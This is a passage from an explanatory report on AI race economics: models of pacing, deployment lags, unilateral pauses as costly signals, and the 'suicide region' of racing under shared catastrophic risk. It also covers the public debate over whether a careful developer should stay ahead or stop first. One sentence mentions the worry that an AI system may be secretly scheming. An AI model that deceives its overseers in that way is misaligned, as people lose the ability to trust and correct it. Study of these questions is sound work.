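| Slow down until level | Both pace | 0.1504 + 0.5488 × 0.4 = 0.3699 |

The leader slows down in the same way in the last two rows, and whether it benefits depends on what the follower does after it catches up. The leader gains 0.0251 if the follower slows down too and loses 0.0052 if it doesn't, so the leader should slow down if it thinks the follower is more than about 17 per cent likely to join it.

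Fear of disaster deters the firms less than one might expect. At a constant hazard of 0.9, two racing firms have a 59 per cent chance of disaster within one unit of time, and disaster is eventually certain. Yet racing lowers each firm's value by only 14 per cent compared with pacing, because the firms discount the future steeply and the race brings profits sooner. At a constant hazard of 0.4, they would prefer the race, which would be worth 0.417, even though disaster would still be certain eventually.

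### Who waits for whom

Even when pacing is an equilibrium, what firms do depends on where they start. In the strategy that Fudenberg and Koh study, a firm that is behind races until it is level. Level firms race if they are below the safety threshold, pace if they are on it, and pause if they are a little above it. If they are far above it, they race, because waiting for safety to catch up would make them give up too much growth and expose them to danger in the meantime.

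In the example, if the hazard is a constant 0.9, the limit under the paper's formulas is 0.062 units of capability above the threshold. Two racing firms would pass that limit in about an eighth of a unit of time. Late restraint can therefore be much harder to sustain than early restraint, even though the firms and the technology have not changed.

On the same assumptions, a leader at the threshold prefers to race rather than wait if the follower is more than about 0.29 behind. In the 2013 race model a longer lead left more room for caution, but here it means the leader loses more by being cautious. The follower does not slow down until it is level, so the leader has to give up its whole lead before the two can pace together.

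### Punishment by a return to racing

Firms can also base their choices on what has happened so far. Fudenberg and Koh consider a "grim trigger", in which both firms pace as long as both have always done so, and race forever once either stops pacing. If the hazard never exceeds (1 − *g*)*α*, this strategy sustains permanent pacing exactly when pacing is worth at least as much as racing to each firm at every stage. The result holds for a wide range of profit functions, including ones that differ between the two firms.

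The threat is credible because racing is the best reply to a rival that races. But both firms would be better off forgiving a breach and going back to pacing, so it is doubtful that they would race forever. A permanent punishment would also be disastrous if one firm mistook an ordinary product release for a breach. The strategy based on current positions is more forgiving because a firm that has fallen behind can catch up, and pacing can then resume.

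The most profitable cooperation may not be the safest. If the hazard is constant and firms are patient enough (*r* plus the hazard is less than *α*), both can earn more in some equilibria than they would by pacing. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh construct, the firms take turns, one racing while the other waits, and both accept a risk of disaster that pacing would avoid. The main example does not meet the patience condition, because its discount rate alone is above *α*.

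### When capabilities are hidden

So far, each firm has seen its rival's capability immediately. Fudenberg and Koh then add a deployment lag of *L* units of time, and assume that a new model earns no profit and creates no danger until the lag ends. A firm that secretly stops pacing can race for *L* units of time before its rival responds. This gives it a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*, which it keeps even if both firms race from then on.

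Pacing survives only if cheating in this way is worth no more than pacing. For the main example with a constant hazard of 0.9, the paper's formula for the value of cheating becomes

*B*(*L*) = (1 − *e*^(−2.4*L*))/2.4 + *e*^(−2.4*L*)/2.9.

The first term covers the period in which the rival is still pacing, and the second covers the race that follows. Pacing is worth 0.4, and *B*(*L*) reaches that value when *e*^(−2.4*L*) is 0.232, which gives a lag of about 0.61 units of time. This limit is calculated from the formula, and Fudenberg and Koh do not report it. At that lag, the cheating firm's lasting lead of 0.30 makes its profit 36 per cent higher than in a level race.

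A shorter lag makes pacing possible, but a firm may still doubt that its rival will pace. The same payoff formula shows how much trust the firm needs. Suppose each firm either races from the start or paces until it sees its rival racing and then races too.

| Deployment lag | Racing against a rival that paces at first | Pacing at first against a rival that races | Belief in a pacing rival needed to pace |
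|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.345 | 0.345 | None |
| 0.1 | 0.360 | 0.316 | 42% |
| 0.25 | 0.377 | 0.290 | 71% |
| 0.5 | 0.395 | 0.269 | 94% |
| 0.61 | 0.400 | 0.265 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.410 | 0.258 | Pacing fails |

With no lag, a firm loses nothing by trying restraint, because it can start racing the moment its rival does. At a lag of 0.25, it gains 0.023 by pacing if its rival paces and loses 0.055 if its rival races, so pacing is worthwhile only if the firm is at least 71 per cent confident that its rival will pace too. The confidence a firm needs rises quickly with the lag, because secrecy increases both the gain from cheating and the loss from misplaced trust.

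The limit also depends heavily on the danger. The same calculation gives a maximum lag of 0.09 if the hazard is 0.6 and 0.35 if it is 0.8. Once the effective hazard reaches the upper cutoff of 1, pacing can survive any lag, because the danger alone is enough to keep a firm from outrunning safety, even if its rival would never find out.

These numbers do not translate into months. If a unit of time were a year, a discount rate of 3 would make a dollar of profit a year away worth only five cents today. The other figures would sound plausible for AI companies, with the profits of two racing firms growing about 2.7-fold a year and a maximum lag of about seven months. More patient firms can tolerate a longer lag. Lowering *r* from 3 to 2 raises the maximum lag from 0.61 to about 0.98.

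The assumption that a model creates no danger before it is deployed is also doubtful for AI. Thieves can steal an unreleased model, and a company's own staff may already be using it for research. If unreleased models are dangerous too, a firm that cheats takes on risk sooner, which makes cheating less attractive than the formula implies.

Anything that reveals internal progress sooner shortens the lag, and Fudenberg and Koh suggest using embedded evaluators to do this. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power and that an independent auditor check the figures. A rival could then see a company shift computing power into capability research before any new model appeared. The rival could still miss progress at a company that had learned to get more capability from the same computing power.

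### Faster safety work, higher risk and patience

Pacing is easier to sustain in the September model when safety advances faster, the hazard is higher or firms are more patient. When safety advances faster, pacing firms can grow faster too, so racing offers less extra profit. In the main example, with a constant hazard of 0.9, permanent pacing is impossible if *g* is below 0.1, and racing from every position is no longer an equilibrium if *g* is above 0.55.

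This second result depends on the danger jumping as soon as capability passes the threshold. If the danger instead rises steadily from zero, the racing equilibrium can persist even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can. A racing firm then gets ahead of safety very slowly, so the danger takes a long time to build up.

Patience matters for a similar reason. If the hazard rises during a race, a patient firm gives more weight to the later, more dangerous years. If the hazard is constant, every year is equally dangerous, so patience does not change the two cutoffs.

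### A rival that may never stop

*Racing to Ruin*, which Fudenberg and Koh released two months earlier, assumes that stopping is permanent. Each firm advances at full speed until it stops, and the hazard lasts until both have stopped. If each firm immediately sees the other stop, the race cannot go beyond the point where the hazard outweighs the proportional gain in profit from a little more capability. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and then prefer to stop too.

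If news of a stop takes time to arrive, the first firm to stop loses ground while the danger continues. The paper illustrates this with firms that are already past the point where both would prefer to stop, with *r* = 0.1, *α* = 0.5, *β* = 0.25 and a constant hazard of 1. Stopping together is worth 10 and racing forever only 1.18. Fudenberg and Koh show that racing until disaster is an equilibrium if news arrives at a rate below

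*rα*/(hazard − *α* + *β*),

which is 1/15 here, or an average delay of 15 units of time. With faster news, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium. Each would still rather stop second, so the race can continue for a while, but the expected overrun shrinks as the news gets faster.

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm may be an irrational type that never stops. With an average delay of two units of time, their formulas give the following results for the same example.

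| Chance that the rival is rational | Outcome between two rational firms |
|---|---|
| Below about 9% | They race until disaster in every equilibrium |
| About 9% to 17% | Stopping at once and racing until disaster are both equilibria |
| 50% | They race forever with a probability of at most 4.4% |

Very little trust is enough here because stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing. Firms with less to gain from a joint stop would need more trust.

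Faster news can make it harder for firms to stop racing before it makes it easier. Suppose each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational at about 8 per cent. If news takes somewhat longer than 2.3 units of time to arrive on average, rational firms can coordinate on stopping at once. If the average delay is between 0.56 and 2.3 units, every equilibrium is a race to disaster, because each firm would rather keep racing until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. Below 0.56 units, news arrives fast enough to make stopping first worthwhile. In the September model, a shorter delay never makes pacing harder, but that model assumes firms don't doubt each other's rationality.

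The July paper also qualifies the idea that greater danger encourages restraint. If reaching a given capability creates a danger that remains after everyone has stopped, raising the hazard by the same amount at every level makes the race longer, because firms expect less of a future to protect. Fudenberg and Koh call this effect "nothing left to lose". Restraint depends on how much extra danger the next advance would add. In the September model, the danger also continues during a pause, but safety work eventually removes it. Fear of a shared disaster is therefore a much better reason to pause if the pause can make existing systems safe.

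### More firms, disputed danger and the cost of safety

Both papers model two firms, but there are at least four main frontier developers. With perfect monitoring, the argument in *Racing to Ruin* extends to any number of firms, because each firm that stops knows the others will see it. The number of labs matters a great deal when they cannot respond to each other, as in Gan's model, where each lab commits a fixed share of its computing power to capability research. In the baseline scenario, each lab commits 11 per cent when there are two labs, 50 per cent when there are three and 95 per cent, the most the model allows, when there are four. The probability of catastrophe is 53 per cent with two labs, 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four.

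Gan also finds that a voluntary pledge to keep to the best common pace would not hold, because each lab would gain by speeding up. This does not contradict Fudenberg and Koh, since labs with fixed shares cannot punish a broken pledge. Threats are not always necessary, though. According to UChicago News, competitors in the one-shot model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues should respond to a firm's credible commitment to caution by slowing down too.

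In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the firms also agree on how dangerous the technology is and how far safety has advanced. Suppose instead that one firm in the main example believes the hazard is 0.9 and the other believes it is 0.4. The second values racing at 0.417 and pacing at 0.4, so it races. If the two are level, the first also does better by racing, because its restraint would not reduce the danger. Firms therefore pace only if all of them are worried enough, and one optimistic firm can start a race that the others consider reckless.

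Finally, safety advances at speed *g* in the September model without any firm devoting resources to it. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and customers. Moving computing power from customers to safety research early on cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent in the baseline scenario, but customers get less service. If safety knowledge spreads between companies, each has a reason to leave the research to the others. Safety would then advance more slowly, which could leave the firms in the region where only racing is an equilibrium.

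## Two views of what a careful firm should do alone: stay ahead or stop first

A developer that worries more than its rivals can't count on them to slow down with it, as the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's models can. It can try to stay at the front, hoping to influence other companies and to have time for safety work when the danger is greatest. Or it can begin a unilateral pause, halting its capability work without a prior agreement, and hope that rivals follow. In autumn 2026 several prominent writers argued in public about which is right. Some people on both sides would prefer a pause that included everybody, but they disagree about what to do without one.

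### The race to the top

Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top". The phrase does not mean building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. It means showing that careful practices are possible and using market pressure to spread them. The argument has four premises:

1. Many organizations can build powerful AI, and the danger depends on how they build it.
2. A company with good practices pushes rivals to adopt them, because rivals can use its published safety research and have to compete with it for staff and customers.
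3. This push is stronger when the company is in the lead.
4. The safety gained in this way outweighs the danger added by speeding up the whole field.

The second premise has some support, even from critics. Amodei cites the pressure from job candidates described earlier, reporting that it works almost every time. The pseudonymous CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, considers the strategy deeply flawed but grants that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. Anthropic also committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and a White House accord calls for similar steps across the industry.

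This kind of pressure probably works best on practices that are visible and cheap. A job candidate can read a company's safety policy but can't see how much computing power it uses for testing. A rival could copy the policy and spend less on testing, and if the race models are right, it would be most tempted to do so when the race was close.

On the third premise, Amodei adds that a company behind the leader still has some influence, though less. So a developer that paused and fell from first to third would lose only part of its power to set an example.

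The fourth premise is the hardest to test. Amodei admits that being ahead "accelerates the field" and that Anthropic has made many mistakes in managing this tension, but he thinks the company's record supports the strategy overall. The strategy makes the world safer only if a leader's example lowers the chance of disaster by more than the faster race raises it. Nobody can tell from the company's record whether this is true, because nobody can observe an AI industry in which Anthropic never existed.

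Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and AI can be built safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Much depends on this claim, because if careful work is not enough to make AI safe, it won't be enough when rivals copy it either.

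### Alexander's fallback plan

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, made a different case for staying ahead in the essay *Against SURA* ("stop unilaterally, raise awareness"). Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Alexander's definition in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Under SURA, companies that take the danger seriously must stop, even if they expect the race to go on without them. Their employees should quit, including those who work on safety and those who think their company is better than its competitors. Countries that take the danger seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, whatever other countries do.

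Alexander's first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and the second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies, according to Alexander's reply quoted at length in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026). The dispute is about "Plan C", the fallback if there is no global pause. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, describes the plan in four steps in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026).

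1. Safety-minded companies race, and widen their lead over the others as much as possible.
2. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree on a pause among themselves.
3. They put all their effort into making one AI system safe.
4. They release it at the last moment before the other companies catch up.

The argument for this plan assumes that a global pause would be best but probably won't happen, so much of humanity's chance of survival depends on the fallback. The fallback works only if careful companies are ahead when it matters. A careful company that stops alone gives up that position, and a careful employee who quits leaves the company with fewer people to push it to use its lead well. Alexander concludes that SURA ruins the fallback for the sake of a global pause, and doubts that it even makes one more likely.

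Mowshowitz accepts the first premise, calling it Alexander's strongest point, but disputes the rest. Mowshowitz thinks it is clear that people who leave AI companies and raise the alarm help the cause of a pause. Mowshowitz also thinks reasonable forms of stopping would probably help even the fallback, though the direction of the effect is uncertain and extreme forms could harm it.

Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, reaches Alexander's conclusion by way of economics. In this view AI companies can reduce the danger by taking costly steps, such as closer monitoring during training or delays when something looks risky. The market doesn't reward these steps, so only a company with a lead and some market power can afford them. If the leading companies paused now, the others would catch up, and every company would then take more risks. (Mechanize, a company that was hiring software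 engineers, sponsored the post, and Decker states that the sponsor had no influence on it.)

Decker also thinks a pause now would come too early. In Decker's view, AI has no realistic path to killing everyone for at least three years, partly because there are far too few robots for an AI system to survive a catastrophe it caused. Decker compares a pause in 2026 to OpenAI's 2019 decision to hold back GPT-2, a language model that now looks harmless.

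This is a reason to save a lead for later only if the lead will last until then. The leading American companies are only a few months apart, so first place could change many times in three years. Late restraint can also be harder to sustain than early restraint, as it is in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

### Whether a lead gets spent on safety

Alexander and Decker both assume that a careful company with a lead will use it for safety. The race models give different results on this. In the 2013 model, a longer lead allows more precautions, but in Fudenberg and Koh's September model, a leader that is too far ahead keeps racing.

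The lead may also be too short. According to CA23, Anthropic's real strategy is to race to the most capable AI it can control and then spend its lead, which will probably be less than a month, on alignment research. Lifland and colleagues think the research needs more than a year or two. If both estimates are right, the lead would provide less than a tenth of the time needed.

The fallback would give the group a longer lead than a single careful company could get by racing, because its members would no longer have to worry about each other. By Amodei's estimates, the lead might be six to twelve months if all the American companies joined, instead of a few months. But the members would have to trust each other to stop, and a group that included all the American leaders would already amount to a national pause.

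Uncertainty about rivals shrinks the usable lead further. Suppose the careful group thinks its nearest competitor is equally likely to be one, three or five months behind. Its average lead is three months, but if it pauses for slightly longer than that, it has a two-in-three chance of being overtaken. To avoid that risk entirely, it can pause for only one month. The last step of the plan, releasing a system just before others catch up, requires knowing how close they are, which the deployment lag hides.

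The group must also recognize when to stop. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, distinguishes three abilities that safe development requires: making new capabilities safe, judging how dangerous they are, and holding development back when necessary. Under Alexander's fallback, a lead gives the companies time for the first, but it does not help much if they misjudge the danger or can't bring themselves to stop.

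Buterin's more basic objection is that the fallback amounts to the same thing as openly racing for dominance. In both cases, a company decides that it is one of the good ones and accelerates so that the bad ones don't get there first. Buterin applies the old moral test of asking whether the world would be better if everyone behaved this way, which would mean every developer racing in the belief that it is the careful one.

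Alexander could answer that the companies do differ, and that it matters which of them wins. That is fair, but a company's good opinion of itself is weak evidence that it is the careful one. Also, until the plan's second step, a company that intends to stop behaves just like one that doesn't, so its rivals learn nothing about its intentions. The careful companies would then have to agree on a pause after years of racing each other, just when winning looked most valuable, and Alexander accepts that they might fail.

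The two sides also argue by analogy. Alexander would not ask Ukraine to surrender on the grounds that war is evil, or ask one country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs. In one of the cases Pace offers in reply, a drug cartel in Mexico is preparing to overthrow the government, and a group of citizens arms itself to overthrow the government first, promising to restore democracy afterwards. Pace asks whether a government that had stopped the cartel should then reward the citizens or arrest them too.

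The analogies differ in how dangerous it is for the better side to win. A Ukrainian victory does not threaten the world, but a well-meaning coup could still destroy a democracy. For AI, the value of keeping the careful company ahead depends on how much safer its system would be. If that system had a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster and its rival's had a 70 per cent chance, the careful company's lead would be worth a great deal. If the figures were 65 and 70 per cent, the lead would be worth very little, and even a modest chance of getting everyone to stop would be worth more.

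### Stopping first, with a way back

Irving (2026) argues in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that Alexander attacks a weak version of the proposal. In Irving's version, a frontier developer announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability experiments too. It defines the pause around its own teams and projects, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with everyone else, and offers to adapt the definition as others join. It moves its capability researchers to alignment and product work instead of dismissing them. If the pause does not lead others to pause, the developer resumes training.

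The case for stopping first rests on three premises. The first is that the developer loses only a limited amount by pausing, because it resumes work if no joint pause follows. The second is that actually stopping changes what rivals and governments believe about the developer. The third is that a joint pause would be valuable enough that a modest chance of getting one justifies that loss.

The first premise is plausible for a short pause. *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an imaginary dialogue by Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, points out that a pause in training new models need not interrupt the use of existing ones. (The dialogue's supporter proposes a pause by both the United States and China, but the opponent keeps objecting to a pause by one side.) A developer could therefore keep earning money from its current models, and the researchers it had moved to product work might improve them.

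Stopping could hurt a firm more if investors lost confidence. wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that rapid progress depends on investment momentum that would be difficult to restart, so a pause would probably become an "AI winter", a long period of low funding and slow progress. This argument concerns a pause by the whole field. If one company stopped alone, its investors might move their money to its rivals, which would be worse for that company and would not slow the field.

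In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) thinks a pause in AI development is very unlikely to last for an extremely long time, and that the harm from stopping too much would be tiny compared with the harm from stopping too little. Grace is weighing harms to society. A company that pauses bears much of the losses itself but shares the benefit with everyone, so it could rationally reject a pause that Grace would welcome.

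Decker also objects that a pause lasting until alignment is solved would never end, because nobody will ever know for certain that an AI system is not secretly scheming. This is a strong objection to waiting for proof, but a weaker one to waiting for strong evidence. It does not apply to Irving's pause, whose end depends on what rivals do.

Lifland and colleagues propose something similar on a larger scale. They would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to signal seriousness to China, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race, development would resume, but only as fast as necessary to avoid losing. The proposal is for countries, and although its reasoning about signals also applies to companies, a company cannot offer a foreign government a treaty.

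An unconditional pause needs a different justification, because it continues even if no rival responds. Some of its supporters hold that it is wrong to help build something that might kill everyone, whatever others do. This is a moral claim, so a calculation of how rivals will respond cannot refute it. Mowshowitz finds it persuasive, although he does not usually judge actions by fixed moral rules.

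### A pause as a costly signal

If a chief executive says that AI is dangerous, rivals may suspect an attempt to slow them down. A company that pauses gives something up, so a pause can be better evidence of what it believes than a warning. The following example shows when this works.

Suppose a developer is considering a two-month halt in capability work. It is either worried, in which case it would keep to a joint pause, or unworried, in which case it would leave one as soon as that paid. Its rival thinks that the two are equally likely. The other assumptions are:

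- **Price.** The pause costs the developer 1, whether or not the rival follows.
- **Chance of a match.** There is a 30 per cent chance that the rival is willing to follow a developer it trusts. As in the assurance game, it needs to be at least two-thirds sure that the developer is worried. Otherwise it never follows.
- **Value of a match.** A joint pause is worth 10 to a worried developer and 2 to an unworried one, which has less fear of a disaster.

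If developers lost nothing by pausing, both kinds would pause. The rival would learn nothing from it, would still be only 50 per cent sure that the developer was worried, and would not follow. If pausing means a loss of 1, a worried developer expects a net gain of 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2 from it, while an unworried developer expects 0.3 × 2 − 1 = −0.4. Only worried developers then pause, so a rival that sees a pause can be sure that the developer is worried.

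If the loss from pausing is between 0.6 and 3, all worried developers pause and no unworried ones do. Above 3, even a worried developer would not pause. Below 0.6, some unworried developers would pause too, which would make willing rivals less likely to follow.

This holds only if the rival can check that the pause is real. If an unworried developer can announce a pause and secretly keep working, it loses very little by doing so, perhaps 0.2, and gains more, perhaps 6, if the rival stops, because it pulls ahead.

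| Developer | Price | Value of a match | Expected gain from announcing a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| Unworried, rival can check | 1 | 2 | −0.4 |
| Unworried, works in secret | 0.2 | 6 | 1.6 |

In the last case the signal fails completely. If the rival were likely enough to match a pause that worried developers would pause, all the unworried ones would pause too. The rival's estimate would then return to 50 per cent and it would not follow, so a worried developer would have no reason to pause.

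The example leaves out the chance that rivals would have slowed down anyway. More generally, a pause is worthwhile if the increase in the chance of a joint pause, multiplied by the value of a joint pause, is greater than the developer's loss from pausing. If that loss is 1 and a joint pause is worth 10, a temporary pause has to raise the chance of a joint pause by more than 10 percentage points. If an open-ended pause led to a loss of 8, because the developer fell far behind, it would have to raise the chance by more than 80 points. Irving's condition that training resumes if nobody follows therefore greatly reduces the increase needed to justify a pause.

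The more rivals there are, the less likely they are to all match a pause. If three companies must all follow and they decide independently, each must be about 67 per cent likely to do so for the chance that all three follow to be 30 per cent. A pause could also backfire, as Ding says safety warnings can, if rivals take it as a sign that the developer has built something remarkable. A 20 per cent chance of provoking a faster rival, with a loss of 4 if that happens, would reduce the worried developer's expected gain from 2 to 1.2.

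### What rivals can see and how they interpret it

There is no agreed estimate of how much a company loses from a real pause. Lifland and colleagues estimate that the six-week delay Amodei called very substantial postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because other research continues, though they think the true figure is slightly higher. A rival that accepted their estimate might conclude that Anthropic gave up little by delaying, and so learn little about Anthropic's beliefs from the delay. But the commercial cost of releasing a product later could be much higher than the effect on research suggests.

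Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for capability research. Lifland and colleagues estimate that keeping this up throughout a period of very rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. This form of restraint would slow a company more, but rivals would find it harder to observe because it applies to the company's internal use of a model.

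*AI pause will likely backfire*, an earlier online discussion, includes the objections that a halt announced by one company is not credible without assurances and that it favours the least responsible developers. The first objection applies to Irving's plan. A company that defines its pause in terms of its own teams can start quickly, but outsiders will struggle to tell whether a project counts as capability research. Embedded evaluators could check this, and the audits of computing power that Larsen and Dean propose would show whether large training runs had stopped. Neither would reveal every new idea that researchers had during the pause and could use as soon as it ended.

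Even a pause that rivals can verify may have more than one explanation. A company might stop because it is afraid of its next model, because its security needs work, or because it is short of chips. A pause is the clearest signal of concern about the model when the company gives up something it would otherwise have wanted to do.

Rivals may also read restraint as a way of protecting a lead. According to Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, the other company heads endorsed a slower pace in September within a day of Amodei's call. A company gives up almost nothing by agreeing in this way, so its agreement is weak evidence of what it would do. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, reported in the state-run *Global Times* that Chinese experts saw the American debate as an attempt to contain China. They were responding to words, and a pause that involved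 real sacrifice might have impressed them more. Still, their reaction is a reason not to assume that others will take restraint as a sign of fear.

Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a pacing agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. A company that is behind might refuse to pause for the same reason, since stopping at the same time as the leader would preserve the leader's advantage. A leader that wants others to join a pause may therefore have to let them catch up first, as in Fudenberg and Koh's strategy, and so give up some of the lead that Alexander and Decker want it to keep.

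### Whether to promise first or stop first

A developer could avoid the disadvantage of pausing alone by promising to stop only if others do. Irving disputes Alexander's view that such a promise is strictly easier to obtain than a promise to stop alone. The argument for Alexander's view is that any company willing to stop alone should also be willing to stop with everyone else, and many companies would stop only if everyone else did.

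Irving objects that after making the promise, the company has to decide whether its rivals have really stopped, using ambiguous evidence and guesses about strategy, and companies don't usually act on evidence of that kind. A rival might halt its largest training runs but continue with smaller experiments. A company that would rather keep going could always find a reason to say the condition had not been met.

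If two developers each promise to pause when the other does, both can keep racing without breaking their word. This is the assurance game again, and the promises do not determine which of its two equilibria results. They could if the companies also agreed on a starting date and a way to check that both had paused; otherwise, one company has to pause first.

Irving's plan has the same problem, because the developer must judge whether others have followed before it decides to resume. But while the evidence is unclear, a company that has already paused stays paused, whereas one that has made a conditional promise keeps racing. A fixed date for the decision would limit what the company loses by staying paused, and rivals would know how long they had to respond.

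### The facts on which the two sides part

Mowshowitz thinks the practical differences between the two sides are smaller than they may appear. They still disagree about how much time safety research needs. If a few months of concentrated work at the critical point would be enough, a joint lead could provide that time, and a careful company has good reason to stay near the front. If the work takes many years, no company has a long enough lead, and a lead is mainly useful as something to trade for an agreement.

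Alexander and Irving also differ on how rivals would respond to a pause. Alexander's argument is strongest if less careful companies would continue anyway, and Irving's is strongest if a real halt would lead some of them to stop too. The response of the companies closest to the leader matters most, since a pause that only distant competitors joined would protect nobody. The value of staying ahead also depends on how much safer the careful company's AI would be than that of the company that took its place.

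Finally, they disagree about when the danger will arrive. Decker expects at least three years without an existential threat, in which case a pause in 2026 would waste a firm's lead. Lifland and colleagues want to stop as soon as possible because they think there is already too little time for safety research.

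## How the size of the prize and of the risk decides between racing and waiting

Economists have a standard theory of when to take an irreversible step, and it bears on whether a pause in 2026 would come too early. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, illustrates it with a widget factory. The factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever at no further cost. A widget sells for $100 today, but next year the price will change to either $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there.

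At an interest rate of 10 per cent, a firm that builds now can expect a profit of $300 in today's money. A firm that waits a year and builds only if the price has risen can expect $386, because it avoids owning a factory in a bad market. Waiting is better by $86, even though building now is profitable.

Releasing a powerful AI system is like building the factory, because a developer can't fully undo the release and learns more about whether the system is safe by waiting. On this theory, greater uncertainty should make developers more patient.

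But the theory assumes that the opportunity will still exist next year. Pindyck notes that a firm may be unable to wait if a competitor is about to enter a market with room for only one. If a rival has a probability *c* of building first and leaving the firm with nothing, waiting is worth $386 × (1 − *c*). This falls below $300 once *c* is above about 22 per cent, so even a modest risk of losing to a rival can cancel the value of waiting.

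### A disaster that strikes leader and follower alike

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) studies two states racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, where one state's failure ruins the other too. The calculation uses only values and probabilities, so it also applies to firms.

Let *V* be the value of the system if it works as intended, π the probability that it does, *I* the cost of deploying it and *D* each player's loss from a disaster. The follower gets a share *S* of the value. The expected payoffs are:

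- Leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- Follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

Both lines contain the expected loss from a disaster, (1 − π)*D*, so it drops out when a player compares leading with following. The player is indifferent between them when

*V* = *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)π),

and prefers to lead if *V* is higher. However, leading has a positive expected payoff only if *V* is above (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / ((1 − *S*)π). Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", because players in it hurry to deploy even though they expect to lose by it.

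For example, suppose deployment costs 10, the system has an 80 per cent chance of working and the follower gets nothing. Each player then prefers to lead when *V* is above 12.5. If a disaster costs each player 200, leading has a positive expected payoff only when *V* is above 62.5. The table gives the payoffs when *V* is 40.

| Loss from a disaster | Leading | Following | Advantage of leading |
|---|---|---|---|
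| 0 | 22 | 0 | 22 |
| 100 | 2 | −20 | 22 |
| 200 | −18 | −40 | 22 |
| 400 | −58 | −80 | 22 |

A worse disaster lowers the payoffs from leading and following equally, so it does not deter the players from racing. It also widens the suicide region, whose upper end rises from 62.5 to 112.5 when the loss doubles from 200 to 400. Tan infers that a limited accident would not slow the race just by showing how bad a larger one would be. By the same formula, though, an accident could slow the race by showing that failure is likely. If the players came to think the system had only a 20 per cent chance of working, the payoff from following would be 2 higher than the payoff from leading.

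The result depends on the assumption, built into the follower's payoff, that the rival will deploy at once and with the same chance of disaster. Tan defends this assumption for a race already under way. But in a nuclear standoff, a side that waits can keep the peace, and there Tan's formula for when to strike first does include the size of the disaster.

A developer may not know which of these situations it is in. Suppose that if it waits, the rival deploys with probability *r*, and that if neither deploys, both get 0. With a loss of 200, deploying is worth −18 and waiting is worth −40*r*, so deploying is better only if *r* is above 45 per cent. The threshold rises to about 73 per cent for a loss of 400 and 89 per cent for a loss of 1,000. The size of the disaster therefore matters again once there is a real chance that the rival will also wait.

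Differences in how careful the developers are also matter. A developer that thinks its own system has an 80 per cent chance of working and its rival's only 70 per cent can reduce the chance of disaster by deploying first. This adds 20 to the advantage of leading if the loss is 200, and 40 if the loss is 400. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". It expresses the argument for keeping a careful company ahead, and it means that the developers most afraid of a disaster can have the strongest reason to hurry. If the rival is actually more careful, the premium is negative and reduces the advantage of leading.

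A cost that falls only on the leader does not cancel out, so Tan proposes that developers post money before deployment and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. In the example, a penalty of 50 for an unsafe deployment would double the value at which players start to deploy, from 12.5 to 25. It would take a penalty of 400, twice each player's loss from the disaster, to make them wait until their combined gains covered their combined losses. Tan accepts that nobody could post enough money if the disaster were global ruin.

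### When the loss is large enough to make a moratorium attractive

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. They also model two states, each of which chooses once between racing towards superintelligence with an 85 per cent chance of safety and pausing to make its systems completely safe. A state that pauses slows down but stays in the contest, so if both pause, one of them still wins, with a safe system.

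The outcome depends on the loss from a disaster (*C*), the winner's advantage (*W*), the capability gap (Δ) and the uncertainty (σ). *C* and *W* are measured on a scale where a safe win is worth 1 and losing to a safe rival is worth 1 − *W*. If both states make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning follows the formula of Emery-Xu and colleagues, with the decisiveness of the race equal to 1/σ. A state that races while the other pauses improves its position by 0.15.

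Roussel and colleagues describe σ as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but in the formula it works like luck.

If the two states are equally capable, each prefers to pause when the other pauses if

*C* > *W*(1 − exp(−0.15/σ))/0.3 − 1,

and prefers to pause even when the other races if

*C* > 0.85*W*(exp(0.15/σ) − 1)/0.3 − 1.

These boundaries give three ranges for the loss from a disaster.

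| *W* | σ | Both race | Both race or both pause | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | Below 1.59 | 1.59 to 8.86 | Above 8.86 |
| 1 | 0.2 | Below 0.76 | 0.76 to 2.16 | Above 2.16 |
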